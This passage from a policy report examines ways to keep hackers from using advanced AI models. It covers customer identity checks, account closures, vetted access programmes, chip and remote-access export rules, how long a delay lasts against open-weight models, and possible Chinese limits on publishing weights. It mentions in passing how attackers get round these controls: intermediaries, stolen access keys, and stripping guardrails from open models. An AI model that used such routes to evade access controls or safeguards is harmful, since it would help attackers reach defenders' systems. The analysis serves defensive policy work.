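To keep out foreign hackers without shutting out everyone else, a provider has to know something about its customers. It can learn little about a customer's nationality from an email address and a payment card, and nationality is a poor guide to intent. Most foreign users of Fable 5 were presumably no threat, while the order would have allowed an American criminal to use it if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality.

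Providers already restrict customers by location. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than half owned by businesses from countries it does not serve. Combined with checks of identity documents, these rules can deter an amateur who would otherwise sign up under a real name. They are weaker against a contractor with time and money. The GTG-1002 group got hold of Claude accounts, and the operator in Zhuhai reached American tools through an intermediary. A provider could require resellers to identify their own customers, but a reseller that profits from hiding them has little reason to comply. A thief who uses a developer's stolen access key also avoids the identity check.

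An AI company can close an account without knowing who is behind it. This can interrupt a criminal or state group in the middle of an intrusion, though the hackers can open another account or switch to an open-weight model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the guardrails, which also gives police some time to ask the company to preserve it.

Vetted access programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak limit the companies' strongest models for security work to selected organisations. Even a state agency would find it harder to get access, because it would have to break into one of those organisations or recruit someone inside. Insiders are a real risk. Peter Williams, who sold Matrix the eight stolen exploits, worked for a trusted American defence supplier. Vetting also disadvantages defenders who are not selected. The first organisations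 to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were all American, so foreign partners waited longer for a tool meant for defence.

In January 2021 Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for similar checks on rented servers. American cloud companies would have to verify foreign customers' identities, because hackers were renting American machines to attack American targets. Commerce proposed rules three years later that would also have applied to foreign resellers, but had not completed them when Trump returned to office in 2025. Such checks would expose careless criminals and give investigators better records to request. Hackers could still pass them with stolen identities, and would not face them if they rented servers in Hong Kong, as several of the recorded operators did.

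### Limits on chips and their remote use

Chip controls mainly affect the companies that develop models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run the best models. If the restrictions delay the next GLM or DeepSeek model, hackers will also get it later. The policy has since loosened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China increases the computing power available for frontier models, and that officials will struggle to check how buyers use the chips.

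Chinese companies can also use data centres outside China to rent chips that they cannot buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for a rule that took effect on 19 November. (The bureau, like the FBI, now writes "super intelligence" for AI.) The rule regulates the chips, which avoids the dispute over whether remote use is an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

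The threshold shows who the rule is aimed at. BIS measures a chip's power by its "total processing performance" and sets the limit at 12 million for a data centre or a group of linked ones. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800}\approx 760$$

A server with eight such chips can run many large open-weight models, and a data centre could provide about 95 of these servers before the rule applied. The limit could seriously restrict a company training a new model, but an operator who needs one server would stay far below it. A developer might also avoid reaching the limit by hiding its ownership or by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres.

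The Remote Access Security Act would regulate the rental of cloud computing. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that cloud companies would then have to check their customers much as banks do. These checks could catch a Chinese developer renting through a shell company in Singapore, but they would not affect an operator who already has the model's weights and can run it on their own hardware.

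### How much time a delay buys

Withholding a hosted model from hackers helps only until they can download an equally good one. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, as Uren reports from British government tests, an ability that a company withholds in June becomes freely available between October and January.

Defenders can use the interval to find and repair flaws in their software with the restricted model. Uren mentions that the project behind the Linux operating system disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July, probably because people had been finding them with AI. But a repair protects a machine only after its owner installs it.

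Suppose a software company gets access in June, finds a serious flaw and releases a repair at the start of July, when 1,000 servers are exposed. The table uses two invented rates at which servers receive the repair.

| Share of the remaining servers that owners repair each month | Still exposed at the start of October | Still exposed at the start of January |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 125 | 16 |
| One in ten | 729 | 531 |

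If server owners install repairs quickly, the three extra months reduce the number of exposed servers by a factor of eight. More than half the servers are still exposed at the later date if owners are slow. A government that restricts a model therefore gains much more from the delay if it also pushes hospitals and banks to install repairs. Publishing a repair is also risky, because hackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and an older model may be good enough to help them do it.

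The estimate of four to seven months may not hold for a new model. The British tests compared leading American models with Chinese ones released in April, and by July Kimi K3 was already a large advance on those. The gap also varies by skill. By September it had nearly closed for attacks on individual software flaws, but apparently not for long operations. The gap should be measured from when a closed model first has the ability, which may be months before a government decides to restrict it.

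The gap could also grow if chip shortages or better protection against distillation slowed the Chinese developers, or if they stopped publishing weights. But if Anthropic's tests are right, there was no delay for the task that prompted the June order, because Kimi K2.7 could already do it. Before restricting a model, a government should test whether existing open-weight models have the same ability, which takes far less time than a dispute over export law.

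### If China stopped publishing weights

China could do more than the United States to restrict future Chinese models. In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on AI technology, including open-weight models. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 the following month, so no general ban was in force by then.

China could add the weights of its most capable models to its list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. It added recommendation algorithms to that list in August 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok. To cover model weights, it would also have to make clear that posting a file online counts as an export.

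Until now, openness has suited both the companies and the government. Zixuan Li, a product director at Zhipu, said in 2025 that the company needed to be open for people to use its models, and the government has promoted AI as a global public good. Uren thinks Beijing will become less comfortable with openness as the models grow more dangerous, because anyone can remove their guardrails. The Zhuhai operator's autonomous attacks on systems inside China show why removable guardrails might worry the authorities. They may also want to keep a valuable technology at home, or to have something to offer Washington in talks over chips.

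Export limits would give foreign victims some protection against criminals outside China who rely on each new Chinese release. Those criminals would have to keep using older weights, find a leaked copy or switch to another country's models. The limits would do much less about hackers inside China, where a contractor in Chengdu could still use the newest model and a ministry could presumably arrange access for its own staff. The limits would also deny a company like Hugging Face the next version of the model it used to investigate its break-in. The South Korean banks could face attackers with better Chinese models than their own defenders could obtain.

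Beijing would help them more with a rule that required developers to keep their most capable models on their own servers but still let foreign customers use them. Defenders would keep access, and developers would have logs of what hackers did and could close a hacker's account when South Korean police reported it. China would still have to let developers act on such reports, and foreign defenders would have to send sensitive evidence to servers in China, which Hugging Face avoided by running the model itself.
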